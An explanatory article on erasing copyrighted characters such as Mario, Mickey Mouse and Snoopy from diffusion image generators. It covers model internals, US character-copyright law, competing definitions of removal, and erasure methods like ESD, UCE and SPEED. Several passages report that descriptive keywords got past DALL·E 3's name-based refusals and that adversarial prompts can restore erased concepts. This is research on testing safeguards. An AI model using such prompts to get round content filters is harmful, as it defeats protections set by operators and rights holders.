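# Erasing copyrighted characters from diffusion image generators: what counts as successful removal and how it is checked

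## How image generators come to draw copyrighted characters

Concept erasure techniques aim to remove one thing from a trained image generator, such as a cartoon character, nudity or a painter's style, without changing anything else it can draw. An engineer can do this by changing the generator itself or the way it runs. A text-to-image model is a program that turns a written description into a picture. Copyrighted characters are an awkward case because such a model will draw Mario or Pikachu when a user types the name, and sometimes when the user doesn't.

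The character to remove is the target, and the generator before the change is the base model. If the target is Mickey Mouse, a successful removal stops the generator from drawing him in response to any reasonable request, whether the user names him, describes him or types a loose phrase that happens to produce him. The generator can still draw everything else, including Minnie Mouse, ordinary mice and the rest of the requested scene, such as a birthday party. The removal also lasts, so neither a reworded prompt nor a little further training brings him back. Removing Mickey is easy if nothing else has to be preserved. *Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How (Not) to Generate Them* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2024) points out that a system that refuses every request, or answers with a random picture, also avoids copyrighted characters.

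In June 2025, Disney and Universal sued Midjourney, which runs a popular image generator, over what Insurance Journal's *Disney, Universal Sue AI Image Creator Midjourney for Copyright Infringement* (2025) describes as copies of Darth Vader, Elsa, the Minions and other characters. Some prompts in the complaint name a character, but others are as vague as "animated toys", which, according to Georgetown Law, produced scenes from *Toy Story*. The studios want an order that would stop Midjourney from offering its service without protections against reproducing their characters. Midjourney's defence is fair use, according to *Midjourney strikes back* (Grant, 2026). The court has joined a later suit by Warner Bros. to the first, and PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026) shows that in autumn 2026 the parties were still settling how Midjourney would hand over its training data.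 If the studios win their order, Midjourney will need a removal method that works, and somebody will need a way to check it.

### From a prompt to a picture

Most of these generators are diffusion models, which make a picture by starting from random noise and removing it a little at a time. To train one, engineers add a known amount of noise to a captioned picture and have a neural network, called the denoiser, predict that noise. Stable Diffusion, the family of models used in most published work on erasure, follows a design from *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021). An encoder first shrinks the picture to a smaller grid of numbers, called a latent. The denoiser works only on the latent, and a decoder turns the finished latent back into pixels. Shrinking each side of the picture by a factor of four or eight gave the best balance of speed and quality.

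Training then pushes one quantity down:

$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c) \rVert^2\,\right]$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the added noise, $z_t$ is the noisy latent at noise level $t$, $c$ is the encoded caption, and $\epsilon_\theta$ is the denoiser's estimate of the noise, which depends on its adjustable weights $\theta$. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over pictures, noise samples and noise levels. The formula has no term for characters, but the denoiser can learn them through the captions. If many captions contain the word "Pikachu", the denoiser makes smaller errors on those pictures when its weights tie that word to a yellow body and red cheeks, so training moves the weights in that direction.

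*A-STAR* (2023) describes the order in which the trained parts generate an image. A text encoder converts the prompt into embeddings, which are lists of numbers, one for each word or piece of a word. The program draws a random latent, which is pure noise. The denoiser cleans the latent over a series of steps, from 10 to 500 in the experiments of *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*. The decoder then turns the result into an image.

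The prompt gets into the denoiser through layers called cross-attention. For each patch of the latent, the layer computes a query $Q$, and for each text embedding it computes a key $K$ and a value $V$. It combines them as

$$\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

where $d$ is the length of the keys. In words, the better a patch's query matches the key of some word, the more of that word's value flows into that patch. The maps of these matches are readable: in an example from *A-STAR*, the map for "cat" falls on the cat and the map for "bird" on the bird. Two fixed matrices produce the keys and values from the text, and they are a natural place to break the link between a name and a look. Many erasure methods edit them.

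The text encoder produces embeddings not only for the words in a prompt but also for the end of the text and the padding that fills out a short prompt. *Erase but Preserve* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on removing animation characters, draws on earlier findings that these extra embeddings also carry information about layout and content. Replacing only the embedding for "Snoopy" therefore leaves some information about Snoopy in the encoded prompt, so the paper's method changes the end-of-text and padding embeddings as well.

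On its own, a denoiser of this kind tends to follow prompts loosely. The standard remedy is classifier-free guidance, which Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, introduced. During training the engineers blank out the caption at random for some of the pictures, so that one network learns to denoise both with a prompt and without one. At each step of generation, the program gets both guesses and exaggerates the difference between them:

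$$\hat{\epsilon} = \epsilon_\theta(z_t, \varnothing) + s\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, \varnothing)\big]$$

Here $\varnothing$ is the empty prompt and $s$ is the guidance scale. (Ho and Salimans use a weight $w = s - 1$ instead.) At $s = 0$ the prompt has no effect, at $s = 1$ the model uses it as trained, and above 1 the pictures move further towards the prompt but become less varied. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, a scale of 1.5 cut the model's FID from 23.31 to 12.63 on a standard set of captioned photographs. FID, the Fréchet Inception Distance, measures how far one set of images differs statistically from another, so lower is better here. Users can also use guidance as a crude removal tool by replacing the empty prompt with a negative prompt, which contains unwanted words that the formula then pushes the picture away from.

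The early steps set an image's layout, and later steps add the fine detail. *Toward Early Quality Assessment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) examined the denoisers of Stable Diffusion 2 and 3.5 and found that layout and the boundaries of large objects had settled by about 0.2 to 0.3 on its time scale, while fine detail was still missing. *Training-Free Hidden-State Refinement for Flow-Matching Image Generators* (2026) describes the same order in flow-matching models, a newer relative of diffusion. A character's silhouette therefore forms before its costume and markings, so an intervention that starts late may change Mickey's face but leave his ears.

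Newer generators partly depart from this design. SDXL, a larger Stable Diffusion model (Podell, English and colleagues, 2023), has a second text encoder. Stable Diffusion 3 uses a different architecture for the denoiser. GPT-4o is instead an autoregressive model, which builds an image piece by piece, with each piece depending on the ones before it. In their survey *IP Protection in the Era of Visual Generative AI*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) warn that most protection methods were developed on diffusion models and that nobody yet knows how far the findings carry over to other models.

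### CLIP and vision-language models

The text encoder in Stable Diffusion typically comes from CLIP, a model also used to score finished pictures. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) describes CLIP as having two encoders, one for images and one for text, which both produce lists of numbers in the same space. Its makers trained it on 400 million pictures with their accompanying text, in batches of 32,768 pairs. Training raised the cosine similarity (how closely two lists point in the same direction) between each picture and its own text, and lowered it for all mismatched pairs in the batch.

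CLIP can therefore measure how well an image fits a phrase. Researchers can compare a generated image with its prompt and report the similarity, usually called the CLIP score. They can also supply a list of names and take the best match. Used this way, CLIP reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet, an object recognition test, without using any of its 1.28 million labelled training examples. This method always picks a name, even if none fits, because CLIP divides its probability among only the names supplied.

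A vision-language model takes a picture and a written question, such as whether Batman is in the image, and writes an answer. A study by He and colleagues used GPT-4V, an OpenAI model, to make that decision for 50 characters. Li and colleagues used two open models, LLaVA-1.5 and BLIP-3, on 80 animation characters chosen because diffusion models draw them reliably. Even so, unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4 scored only 66.9% with LLaVA-1.5 and 64.7% with BLIP-3, on a scale where lower means more complete erasure. A score after erasure therefore needs to be compared with the base model's score, because a drop to 10% from 65% is a smaller achievement than a drop to 10% from 100%.

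### Why a character is not a memorised picture

Diffusion models sometimes reproduce a training image almost exactly, which researchers call memorisation. They look for it by measuring the distance from a generated image to its nearest neighbour in the training data, either pixel by pixel or with a network built to detect copies. The more often an image occurs in the training set, the more likely the model is to reproduce it, so one remedy is deduplication, which removes the repeats before training.

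He et al. compare copyrighted characters to general concepts, because they appear in many poses, sizes and variations, and conclude that techniques against near-verbatim copying suit them badly. Deduplication removes repeated copies of a picture, but it leaves a thousand different pictures of Mario in the training data, and the model can still learn from them what he looks like. A filter that blocks exact copies also fails, because a request for Mario as an astronaut in a field of sunflowers may produce an image that matches no existing picture. These conclusions about deduplication and filtering are reasoned from how the techniques work, not measured, but Shi et al. concede a similar gap even for ordinary memorisation, where deduplication does nothing about a sensitive picture that occurs only once.

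Experiments by He and colleagues show that an image generator can draw a copyrighted character without being given its name. They worked mainly with Playground v2.5, an open image generator. Prompting with names produced about 60% of the characters they tested, and descriptions of around 60 words that left the name out still produced about 48%. Just two words, "videogame, plumber", consistently produced Mario. Of the several ways they tried to find such keywords, the best was to count which words occur most often alongside the character's name in the captions of LAION, a large collection of captioned pictures. Twenty keywords chosen this way worked better than the full description.

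That last result fits the account of training given above. If captions that mention Mario also tend to mention plumbers and video games, the model learns to partly associate those words with his appearance. Deleting a character's name from the model's vocabulary would therefore achieve little, because the denoiser's weights would still encode the character and many other phrases could still produce it.

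### Where one can intervene

Engineers can first try to keep a character out of a model through its training data. They can filter the data, blur or corrupt it so that the model learns general patterns instead of particular pictures, or train separate components on separate sources and later switch one off. Copyright owners can also add faint perturbations to their images that spoil them for training. These steps all come before the model is finished. To retrain a generator already in use without Mickey Mouse, engineers would have to find every picture of him and pay for the training again.

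An engineer can change a model's weights after it has been trained. The usual approach is to pick a harmless concept such as "mouse", called the anchor, and adjust the model until it draws the anchor where it used to draw the target character. Some methods train the model further, while others calculate the new weights directly.

Some methods leave the weights unchanged and alter the generation process instead, for example by using a negative prompt or by swapping the target's embeddings for others partway through denoising. Shi and colleagues call such methods "flexible behavioral overlays rather than true removal of underlying capability". A company that runs its generator on its own servers can keep the overlay on, but anyone can download Stable Diffusion's weights and run the model without it.

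Finally, an operator can add filters that refuse or rewrite prompts before generation and check pictures afterward. In He and colleagues' tests, OpenAI's DALL·E 3 refused requests for Mario and Batman by name but drew both from descriptive keywords. Rewriting can remove a character's name while keeping most of the other details that identify him. When the team imitated DALL·E's rewriting step with GPT-4, the prompt "Mario" became a request for a video-game character of Italian descent with a bushy mustache, a red cap and blue overalls.

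Concept erasure covers changes to a generator's weights or its generation process. It excludes curating the training data, which happens too early, and filtering, which leaves the generator as able to draw the character as before. A filter can be hard to distinguish from a change to the generation process. A negative prompt counts as erasure because it enters the guidance formula at every denoising step, while rewriting a prompt does not count because it only changes the generator's input. He et al. found that rewriting prompts was insufficient alone and recommend combining it with negative prompts.

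## What has to disappear: the character, not the style or the type

A picture of Mario contains several things, and a removal needs to erase only some of them: his name; the generic type of a plumber in a video game; individual marks, such as the red cap with an M, the moustache and the blue overalls; the combination of those marks on one short, stout man, which is how people recognise him; and the look of the games, with their saturated colours and smooth, toy-like surfaces.

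| Part | In Mario's case | After a good removal |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "Mario", "Super Mario" | No longer produces the character, but still works for other people called Mario |
| Type | A plumber in a video game | Stays, with a different plumber |
| Individual marks | Red cap with an M, moustache, blue overalls | Stay, one at a time, on other figures |
| Combination | All of these on one short, stout man | Goes, however the user words the prompt |
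| Look of the games | Bright colours, rounded and glossy shapes | Stays, for other characters |

Mario is also an ordinary Italian first name, so a model should still be able to draw "my uncle Mario at a barbecue" after the character is removed. The removal should break the link between the name and the character without affecting other uses of the name. The badge on the cap is a borderline case because a red M on a white disc suggests Mario almost by itself.

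How many of the marks can appear together before the figure is Mario again? Chiba-Okabe and Su (2024), in *Tackling Copyright Issues in AI Image Generation Through Originality Estimation and Genericization*, offer a way to measure how far a character stands out from its type. They take an existing picture of the character, $c$, and a prompt, $x$, and compute the average distance between $c$ and the pictures $y$ that a generator makes from $x$:

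$$\text{Originality}(c \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim P(\cdot \mid x)}\big[d(c, y)\big]$$

Here $P(\cdot \mid x)$ is the range of pictures the generator produces for prompt $x$, and $d$ is one minus the cosine similarity of the two pictures' CLIP embeddings. The test on SDXL used five prompts for Mario. The vaguest was "a mustachioed character", three others added a few details such as blue overalls or white gloves, and the most specific listed the whole outfit. Mario's originality was highest against the vaguest prompt and fell gradually as the prompts became more specific, while the generated pictures shared more of his features. No single garment makes the character Mario, and the measure has no cut-off for deciding when a picture shows him.

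It also depends on the generator being able to draw the type without drawing the character, which isn't always possible. Chiba-Okabe and Su found that the phrase "Italian plumber" seems to be strongly associated with Mario. If a base model draws Mario whenever a user asks for an Italian plumber, a successful removal has to change the result for that prompt. A tester who counts every difference from the base model as damage would then mark down a successful removal. A fairer check is whether the model still draws an Italian plumber of some kind after the removal.

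### When copyright protects a character

Copyright usually protects works, such as a film or a comic book. Courts in the United States also protect some characters that recur across works. Judge Sandra Ikuta (2015), in *DC Comics v. Towle*, set out the best-known test, writing for the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court whose territory includes California. Mark Towle was selling replicas of the Batmobile for about $90,000 each. He had copied the cars in the 1966 television series and the 1989 film, which looked different from each other and from the cars in the comics. The court held that the Batmobile was a protected character all the same, and that Towle had infringed. Under its test, a character in a comic book, television programme or film must meet three conditions:

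1. It has "physical as well as conceptual qualities".
2. It is "sufficiently delineated" for people to recognise it as the same character whenever it appears. Its traits have to be consistent, but its appearance doesn't.
3. It is "especially distinctive" and contains some unique expression. A magician in standard magician's clothes fails here.

Mario should easily meet the test for a character protected by copyright. He has a body and a personality, players recognise him from one game to the next, and his appearance distinguishes him from a generic plumber.

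The second condition makes removal harder than it may seem. Ikuta cites earlier rulings that protected James Bond through changes of actor, because he keeps his martinis, his marksmanship and his licence to kill, and Godzilla through changes of design, because he is always a gigantic, fire-breathing prehistoric dinosaur. Turning Mario's cap purple would not be enough if the rest of him stayed the same. But a still picture can show only some of a character's traits. Bond's cold-bloodedness is hard to see in a portrait, so whether a generated image meets the condition depends mostly on visible traits.

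Fame alone doesn't meet the test. The Ford Mustangs called Eleanor in *Gone in 60 Seconds* and other films failed it in 2025, when the Ninth Circuit found, among other things, that the cars had no conceptual qualities (Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center, *Carroll Shelby Licensing, Inc. v. Halicki*). The Supreme Court declined to review the decision that November (IPWatchdog, *SCOTUS Denies Petition Seeking Review of Ninth Circuit's 'Gone in 60 Seconds'*, 2025). The losing side had argued that three other appeals courts do not limit protection to characters that meet these conditions (The Fashion Law, *Can a Car Be a Copyrightable Character?*). If that is right, the same figure could be a protected character in one part of the country but not in another.

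Copyright law has excluded stock types for much longer. Frankfurt Kurnit's *The Batmobile is copyrightable, your cute and fuzzy characters may not be* quotes a 1930 ruling that "the less developed the characters, the less they can be copyrighted". If the first company to put a plumber in a video game could own the idea, nobody else could make a game about plumbers. Erasing plumbers in general along with Mario therefore gives Mario's owner more protection than the law does.

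### Similarity, style and the Snoopy problem

Besides owning a protected character, a claimant must show that the defendant had access to the original and that the new picture is substantially similar to its protected expression. A defence such as fair use can still defeat the claim. IP Update's *Top Gun and all that jazz* (2026) describes how the Ninth Circuit judges similarity in two steps. The extrinsic test objectively compares the works' elements after the court has set aside everything that copyright doesn't cover. In the intrinsic test, ordinary people, usually a jury, judge similarity by the works' overall impression.

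Elements that are unprotected individually can still count when they occur together. Bloomberg Government's *Tattoo Copyright Case Sparks Calls to Replace 'Similarity' Test* recounts a 1970 dispute over greeting cards in which the Ninth Circuit agreed that most elements of the cards, such as common phrases, were free for anyone to use. The court still found infringement because the cards as wholes were similar "in total concept and feel". Similarly, nobody owns moustaches or overalls, but a generator that gives one man all of Mario's distinguishing features has copied their combination.

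The intrinsic test may not last in its present form. In January 2026, a Ninth Circuit panel upheld a jury's finding that a tattoo of Miles Davis was not substantially similar to the photograph the tattooist had traced. In June, the full court threw out that opinion and agreed to rehear the case, according to Bloomberg Law's *Kat Von D Tattoo Copyright Win to Face Full 9th Circuit Review* (2026). This matters for checking erasure because the two usual ways of inspecting a picture resemble the extrinsic and intrinsic tests. Going through a list of marks is something like the extrinsic test, while simply looking at the picture and deciding whether it shows Mario is closer to the intrinsic one.

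Copyright doesn't protect style. The US Copyright Act excludes ideas, methods and concepts, and a general manner of drawing is one of these. Giving a new character the bright, rounded look of a Mario game therefore doesn't infringe by itself. Researchers often don't follow this distinction. Shi and colleagues, for instance, list style mimicry alongside near-duplicate copying as a form of infringement. A company may have good reasons to stop its generator from imitating living artists, but those are separate from a copyright claim over a character. If the purpose is to remove Mario, also removing the look of his games is over-erasure.

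Law professor Matthew Sag named the way character protection and machine training combine the "Snoopy problem". He tried to recreate a particular Salvador Dalí painting by giving Midjourney and Stable Diffusion short descriptions, and the results looked like Dalí's work but not like that painting. When he asked for Snoopy on his red doghouse, both generators drew Snoopy. Sag could find no original that matched any of those pictures, but he thought they probably infringed. He later noted that a recognisable sketch can infringe a character, whereas infringing a literary work requires much closer copying.

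The low legal threshold is one cause, and training is the other, because it teaches a model what the pictures captioned "Snoopy" have in common. The judges in *Towle* looked for much the same thing when they asked for traits that stay consistent and distinctive from one appearance to the next. Ordinary training therefore tends to pick out the part of those pictures that copyright protects most broadly. In the Dalí result, the generators reproduced his style without infringing, since they copied no particular work.

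### Whether the model itself is a copy

In *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright*, Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues (2026) make a general argument about how researchers should measure copyright risk. They place works on a scale from thin protection, such as that of a standard product photograph, which only a near-identical copy infringes, to thick protection, such as that of a well-developed fictional character, which extends to looser imitations. They give the example of generated pictures of Mario that, as far as they know, appear nowhere in the training data. Because such pictures can infringe, memorisation isn't necessary for infringement. It isn't sufficient either, since models also memorise phone numbers, which nobody can copyright, and stock pictures of mannequins, which have little protection if any.

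They would have evaluators look at a model's outputs instead and ask whether a picture is substantially similar to protected expression, whether the similarity is literal, whether it persists across different prompts, and whether similar pictures would have come about without access to the original. The last question separates the type from the character rather well. Many people could independently draw a plumber with a moustache, but someone who had never seen Mario would be very unlikely to draw his whole outfit.

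Cooper and Grimmelmann, whose view Haviv and colleagues describe and oppose, argue that when a model has memorised training data, the model itself is a copy of that data in the legal sense. A German court adopted this position in *GEMA v. OpenAI*. If they are right, a generator might never draw Mario for any prompt that anyone tries and still contain an unlawful copy.

Haviv and colleagues reply that holding information is different from holding a copy. An encrypted file that nobody has the key to arguably isn't a copy of the document inside it, even though it contains the same information. They add that researchers who extract text from models usually supply much of it themselves. In one study, researchers recovered passages of *The Great Gatsby* by prompting a model with other passages from the book.

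This reply is weaker for Mario than for *The Great Gatsby*. A user who gets Mario by typing "videogame, plumber" has contributed almost nothing, so the model must supply the rest. But the opposing view doesn't fit characters well either. Cooper and Grimmelmann define memorisation as the ability to reconstruct a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of a specific piece of training data. A picture of Mario in a new pose isn't a near-exact copy of any specific piece. Their argument would cover him only if a court decided that the model had copied the character rather than individual pictures. *Towle* makes that conceivable, but Haviv and colleagues know of no court that has ruled decisively even on the simpler question of whether outputs infringe.

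This disagreement affects what counts as successful erasure. Reliably keeping Mario out of the pictures is enough if only outputs matter. But if the model itself can be a copy, the engineer also has to show that the weights no longer contain him, which is much harder.

### The Mickey Mouse of 1928

Mario first appeared in 1981, so every version of him is still under copyright. Mickey Mouse is harder. *Steamboat Willie* came out in 1928 and its US copyright expired at the start of 2024. Anyone in the United States may now draw the Mickey of that cartoon, at least as far as copyright is concerned, while many later versions remain protected. (Trademark law still limits the use of Mickey as a brand.)

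Mondaq's *Batmobile to the rescue: clarifying the reach of copyrights in characters* explains, in connection with *Towle*, the rule about derivative works that sets the dividing line. The copyright in a later version covers only what that version added, while the elements it took from an earlier work belong to the earlier copyright. This helped DC Comics because the comics were still protected, so by copying the car in the film, Towle also copied whatever the film had taken from the comics. With Mickey, the same rule works against Disney. The round ears and short trousers of 1928 are now free, and Disney can rely only on later additions, such as the eyes with pupils from the late 1930s or the sorcerer's costume in *Fantasia* (1940). The line also moves every year. Mickey's white gloves date from 1929, so they became free one year after the 1928 design.

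On copyright grounds alone, a model should forget the later additions to Mickey Mouse and keep the 1928 version. But people usually caption pictures of either version "Mickey Mouse", so the captions are little help in separating the two. A company may well prefer to erase every Mickey, which would be simpler and would suit a generator sold worldwide, because other countries calculate copyright terms differently. Its users would then lose a figure they are entitled to draw.

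An engineer could also use the early Mickey as the anchor, so that a request for "Mickey Mouse" produces the black-and-white figure from *Steamboat Willie*. This matches the law more closely than a complete erasure, but the two versions share so many features that a slightly incomplete edit could still produce the modern eyes. This approach would also score very badly on any test that counts every recognisable Mickey as a failure.

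### Why identity and style are hard to separate inside a model

Training does not require a generator to learn the distinctions in the table above. A picture captioned "Super Mario" is likely to show Mario in the games' glossy rendering, with some green pipes and perhaps his brother Luigi, and the model can come to associate all of these with his name.

Varied training data should help the model separate a character from a style. If the training set also contains oil paintings of Mario, embroidered Marios and photographs of people dressed as him, his cap and moustache stay fixed while the style changes, so the model can learn that the character and the style are separate. Characters with a lot of fan art should therefore be easier to erase cleanly than characters who are always drawn in the same style, though this is a guess.

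Some characters, such as Snoopy, are recognizable mostly by how they are drawn. Mario is recognizable even in a photograph of a man in costume, but Snoopy is just a few black lines and some white space. A photograph of a real beagle looks very little like him, while a different dog drawn in Charles Schulz's style starts to resemble him. It may therefore be impossible to remove Snoopy cleanly while keeping that style. Some methods move the target only part of the way towards the anchor, so evaluators have to decide how much of the character must disappear.

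In *From Concept Erasure to Style Purification*, Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026) give some evidence on where a model stores artist styles, objects and celebrities. They tested more than 70 successfully erased concepts of each kind. For each concept, they copied one cross-attention layer at a time from a model with the concept erased into the original model, generated images, and recorded how far the target's score fell. There were 16 such layers, the number in Stable Diffusion 1 and 2. They used CLIP scores for styles and objects, and scores from a face recognition program for celebrities.

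If $E_u$ is the fall that layer $u$ causes by itself, its share of the total effect is

$$p_u = \frac{\max(E_u, 0)}{\sum_{j=1}^{16} \max(E_j, 0)}$$

and the dispersion of the concept is

$$N = \frac{1}{16 \sum_{u=1}^{16} p_u^2}$$

Dispersion is 1 if all 16 layers contribute equally and 1/16, or about 0.06, if only one contributes. Multiplying it by 16 gives a rough count of the layers that matter.

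| | Artist style | Object | Celebrity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dispersion $N$ | 0.702 | 0.635 | 0.229 |
| Rough number of layers that matter | 11.2 | 10.2 | 3.7 |
| Share of the strongest layer | 20.9% | 26.2% | 72.4% |
| Share of the strongest three | 48.4% | 53.9% | 83.6% |
| Share of the strongest five | 65.8% | 70.0% | 89.3% |

Zhang and colleagues also measured how much erasing a target changed pictures of other concepts. For each target they chose eight near neighbours, eight concepts at a middle distance and eight distant ones. If the damage were spread evenly, each group would receive a third of it. By one of their two measures of style change, erasing a style damaged distant concepts (32.5% of the total) almost as much as near ones (34.5%). When the target was an object, the distant group received 29.4% of the damage and the near group 39.4%.

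They conclude that artist styles, unlike ordinary objects, do not form compact units that an engineer can edit locally. The direction of the result is consistent, but the gap is modest. Objects are nearly as dispersed as styles by this measure, and celebrities are the category that stands out. Even that gap is hard to interpret, because celebrities were scored differently. A face recognition program may stop finding a person after a fairly small change to the face, while a CLIP score tends to decline more gradually. Some of the apparent concentration could therefore come from the detector and not from the model.

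The study's three categories do not include copyrighted characters, so it shows only that the kind of concept can matter. Mario might behave like a celebrity, since he too has one name and a fixed set of identifying features, and editing a handful of layers might then remove most of the character. Snoopy might behave more like a style, in which case the edit would have to be broad and the damage would probably spread. Repeating the experiment with a few dozen characters, and with the same judge for every category, would do much to settle the question.

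### Three definitions of removal

People who say that a character "has gone" from a model may mean at least three different things.

Under the narrowest definition, Mario has been removed if a user who types "Mario" gets a different character. This is easy to test, but typing the name is only one way to generate the character.

In a broader sense, a character has been removed when viewers no longer recognise it in the model's pictures, whatever the prompt. This definition comes closest to how people experience a character's identity, and also to the intrinsic test. The result depends on the viewer, because someone who grew up with the Mario games will recognise a half-erased Mario that someone unfamiliar with them would miss.

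Under the legal definition, removal succeeds when no protected expression remains. Unlike the other two definitions, it exempts stock types, style and versions whose copyright has expired. It is also the hardest to apply, because someone must first decide which elements are protected, and lawyers disagree about that even for a single picture.

Suppose an engineer erases Mickey Mouse from a generator. The prompt "Mickey Mouse" now produces an ordinary field mouse, but "a 1928 cartoon mouse steering a steamboat" still produces the black-and-white figure from *Steamboat Willie*. The removal has succeeded by the first definition, because the name no longer produces him. It has failed by the second, because almost anyone would recognise him. It has succeeded by the third, because that version is in the public domain. If the steamboat prompt instead produced Mickey with the eyes of the 1940s, the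 removal would fail by the third definition too. With an obscure character, removal can succeed by the second definition and fail by the third, because viewers who have never seen the original won't recognise it, but its owner may still have a good copyright claim.

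## How a character is taken out

An engineer who removes Mickey Mouse from a generator also has to decide what it should draw instead, and usually picks a replacement concept, called an anchor, such as "mouse". *A Concept is More Than a Word* (Pham, Nguyen et al., 2026) sorts the methods that change a model's weights into two families. Output-based methods train the denoiser to predict the same noise for the character as for the anchor. Attention-based methods change only the cross-attention layers.

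### Training the denoiser to predict something else

An output-based method looks for new weights $\theta'$ that minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\lVert \epsilon_{\theta'}(z_t, t, c_e) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c_a) \rVert^2 + \lVert \epsilon_{\theta'}(z_t, t, c_p) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c_p) \rVert^2\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the base model's weights, $z_t$ for a noisy latent and $t$ for its noise level. The encoded prompts $c_e$, $c_a$ and $c_p$ describe the target, the anchor and a concept to preserve, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all of these. Suppose the prompts are "Mickey Mouse", "mouse" and "Minnie Mouse". The left-hand term is zero when the edited model predicts the same noise for "Mickey Mouse" as the base model predicts for "mouse". A generator builds its picture from these predictions, so it would draw an ordinary mouse. The right-hand term penalises any change in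 the predictions for "Minnie Mouse". Training has to sample latents at many noise levels, which typically takes thousands of steps, according to Pham and colleagues.

ESD (short for "erased Stable Diffusion"), one of the first methods of this kind, appeared in early 2023. It has no right-hand term and no ordinary anchor. As *FlowErase-RL* (2026) sets it out, ESD trains the model so that its prediction for the target becomes

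$$\epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \varnothing) - \eta\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c_e) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \varnothing)\big]$$

where $\varnothing$ is the empty prompt and $\eta$ is a strength that the engineer chooses. This is the formula for classifier-free guidance with a negative scale. At $\eta = 0$ the model would treat "Mickey Mouse" as if the user had typed nothing, and larger values push the picture away from whatever the base model associates with the name. ESD needs no training pictures, only the name.

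ESD has two versions. ESD-x changes only the cross-attention layers and suits targets that depend on particular words, such as artists' styles. ESD-u changes the remaining layers and suits targets such as nudity, which a model may draw whatever the wording of the prompt. Characters fall somewhere between the two, since a model can draw Mario from his name but also from prompts that don't include it. ESD-u is the broader edit, and according to *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing* (2025), it can significantly degrade the concepts that should remain.

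Concept Ablation, also from early 2023, introduced the anchor in its present role. In *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Kumari, Shechtman and colleagues (2023) first tried training the model to do badly on pictures of the target. The longer they trained it, the noisier its pictures became, and its pictures of similar concepts got worse too. They therefore had the user name an anchor to replace the target, either a similar concept or a broader category that contains it. Their anchors were "cat" for Grumpy Cat (a real cat with a famous scowl), "dog" for Snoopy, "fish" for Nemo and "robot" for R2-D2.

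To erase Grumpy Cat, Kumari and colleagues had ChatGPT write 200 prompts containing the word "cat" and used the base model to generate 1,000 pictures from them. They then changed "cat" to "Grumpy Cat" in each prompt. During training, the program adds noise to one of the pictures and moves the model's prediction for the "Grumpy Cat" prompt towards its prediction for the "cat" prompt. Ideally the "cat" prediction would come from an untouched copy of the base model, but they save memory by using the model being trained and blocking gradients through that prediction. They also keep training the model on ordinary pairs of cat prompts and cat pictures, because "Grumpy Cat" contains the word "cat" and the edit could otherwise change what that word means to the model. Erasing a concept takes about five minutes.

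Two later methods put the edit into a small add-on. SPM, from *One-Dimensional Adapter to Rule Them All* (2023), trains a rank-one adapter, the smallest kind of change to a weight matrix, to redirect the target to a substitute. Engineers can move the adapter to other compatible models without retraining it. *Receler* (2023) builds on ESD and trains lightweight modules called erasers. It searches for prompts that bring the concept back and trains the eraser to resist them. A further penalty confines the eraser's effect to the part of the picture where the concept appears. To remove several concepts, Receler averages the outputs of separate erasers.

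### Solving for new cross-attention matrices

An attention-based method takes each matrix $W$ that produces keys or values from the text and replaces it with a matrix $W'$ that minimises

$$\sum_{c_e \in E} \lVert W' c_e - W c_a \rVert^2 + \sum_{c_p \in P} \lVert W' c_p - W c_p \rVert^2$$

where $E$ is the list of targets, each with its own anchor $c_a$, and $P$ is the list of concepts to preserve. After a perfect edit, multiplying the embedding of "Mickey Mouse" by $W'$ gives the key or value that "mouse" used to give. No noisy latents appear in the formula, so the edit needs neither pictures nor denoising.

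Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, introduced the best-known method of this kind, UCE. The unknown matrix appears only inside squares, so they can set the derivative to zero and solve for it directly:

$$W' = \Big(\sum_{c_e \in E} W c_a c_e^{T} + \sum_{c_p \in P} W c_p c_p^{T}\Big)\Big(\sum_{c_e \in E} c_e c_e^{T} + \sum_{c_p \in P} c_p c_p^{T}\Big)^{-1}$$

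The edit takes less than a minute. The second bracket has an inverse only if the listed embeddings span the whole embedding space. *Empty SPACE* (2026) explains that an extra term in the objective guarantees this inverse. When a target and a preserved concept have similar embeddings, the two sums push $W'$ toward different values, and the solution is a compromise.

UCE can erase many targets at once, but erasing too many degrades the model's other images. Gandikota and colleagues erased increasing numbers of artists from Stable Diffusion and measured FID on ordinary captions, where lower is better. FID rose from 14.49 before any edit to 15.09 with 100 artists erased and 72.40 with 500. UCE's compromise between erasing and preserving can also alter the concepts it is meant to preserve. *SPEED* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by allowing only changes to $W$ that have no effect on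 the embeddings in the preserve list, that is, changes in the list's null space. A longer, more varied list permits fewer changes, so SPEED limits the list to the concepts that the erasure would disturb most. It removed 100 celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.4 in five seconds.

*MACE* (2024) trains a separate LoRA module for each target, then merges all the modules into the model with a closed-form calculation. A LoRA module is a pair of small matrices whose product is added to a large, frozen one. In one example, MACE removed Bill Clinton and the style of the painter Brent Heighton together. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) describes MACE as an extension of UCE that can erase up to 100 concepts, but also as computationally intensive and unusable on autoregressive models. UCE itself works on any model with suitable cross-attention matrices. *FlowErase-OPD* (2026)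 adapts ESD to flow-matching models, a newer design, by replacing the noise predictions with the velocities that those models predict at each step.

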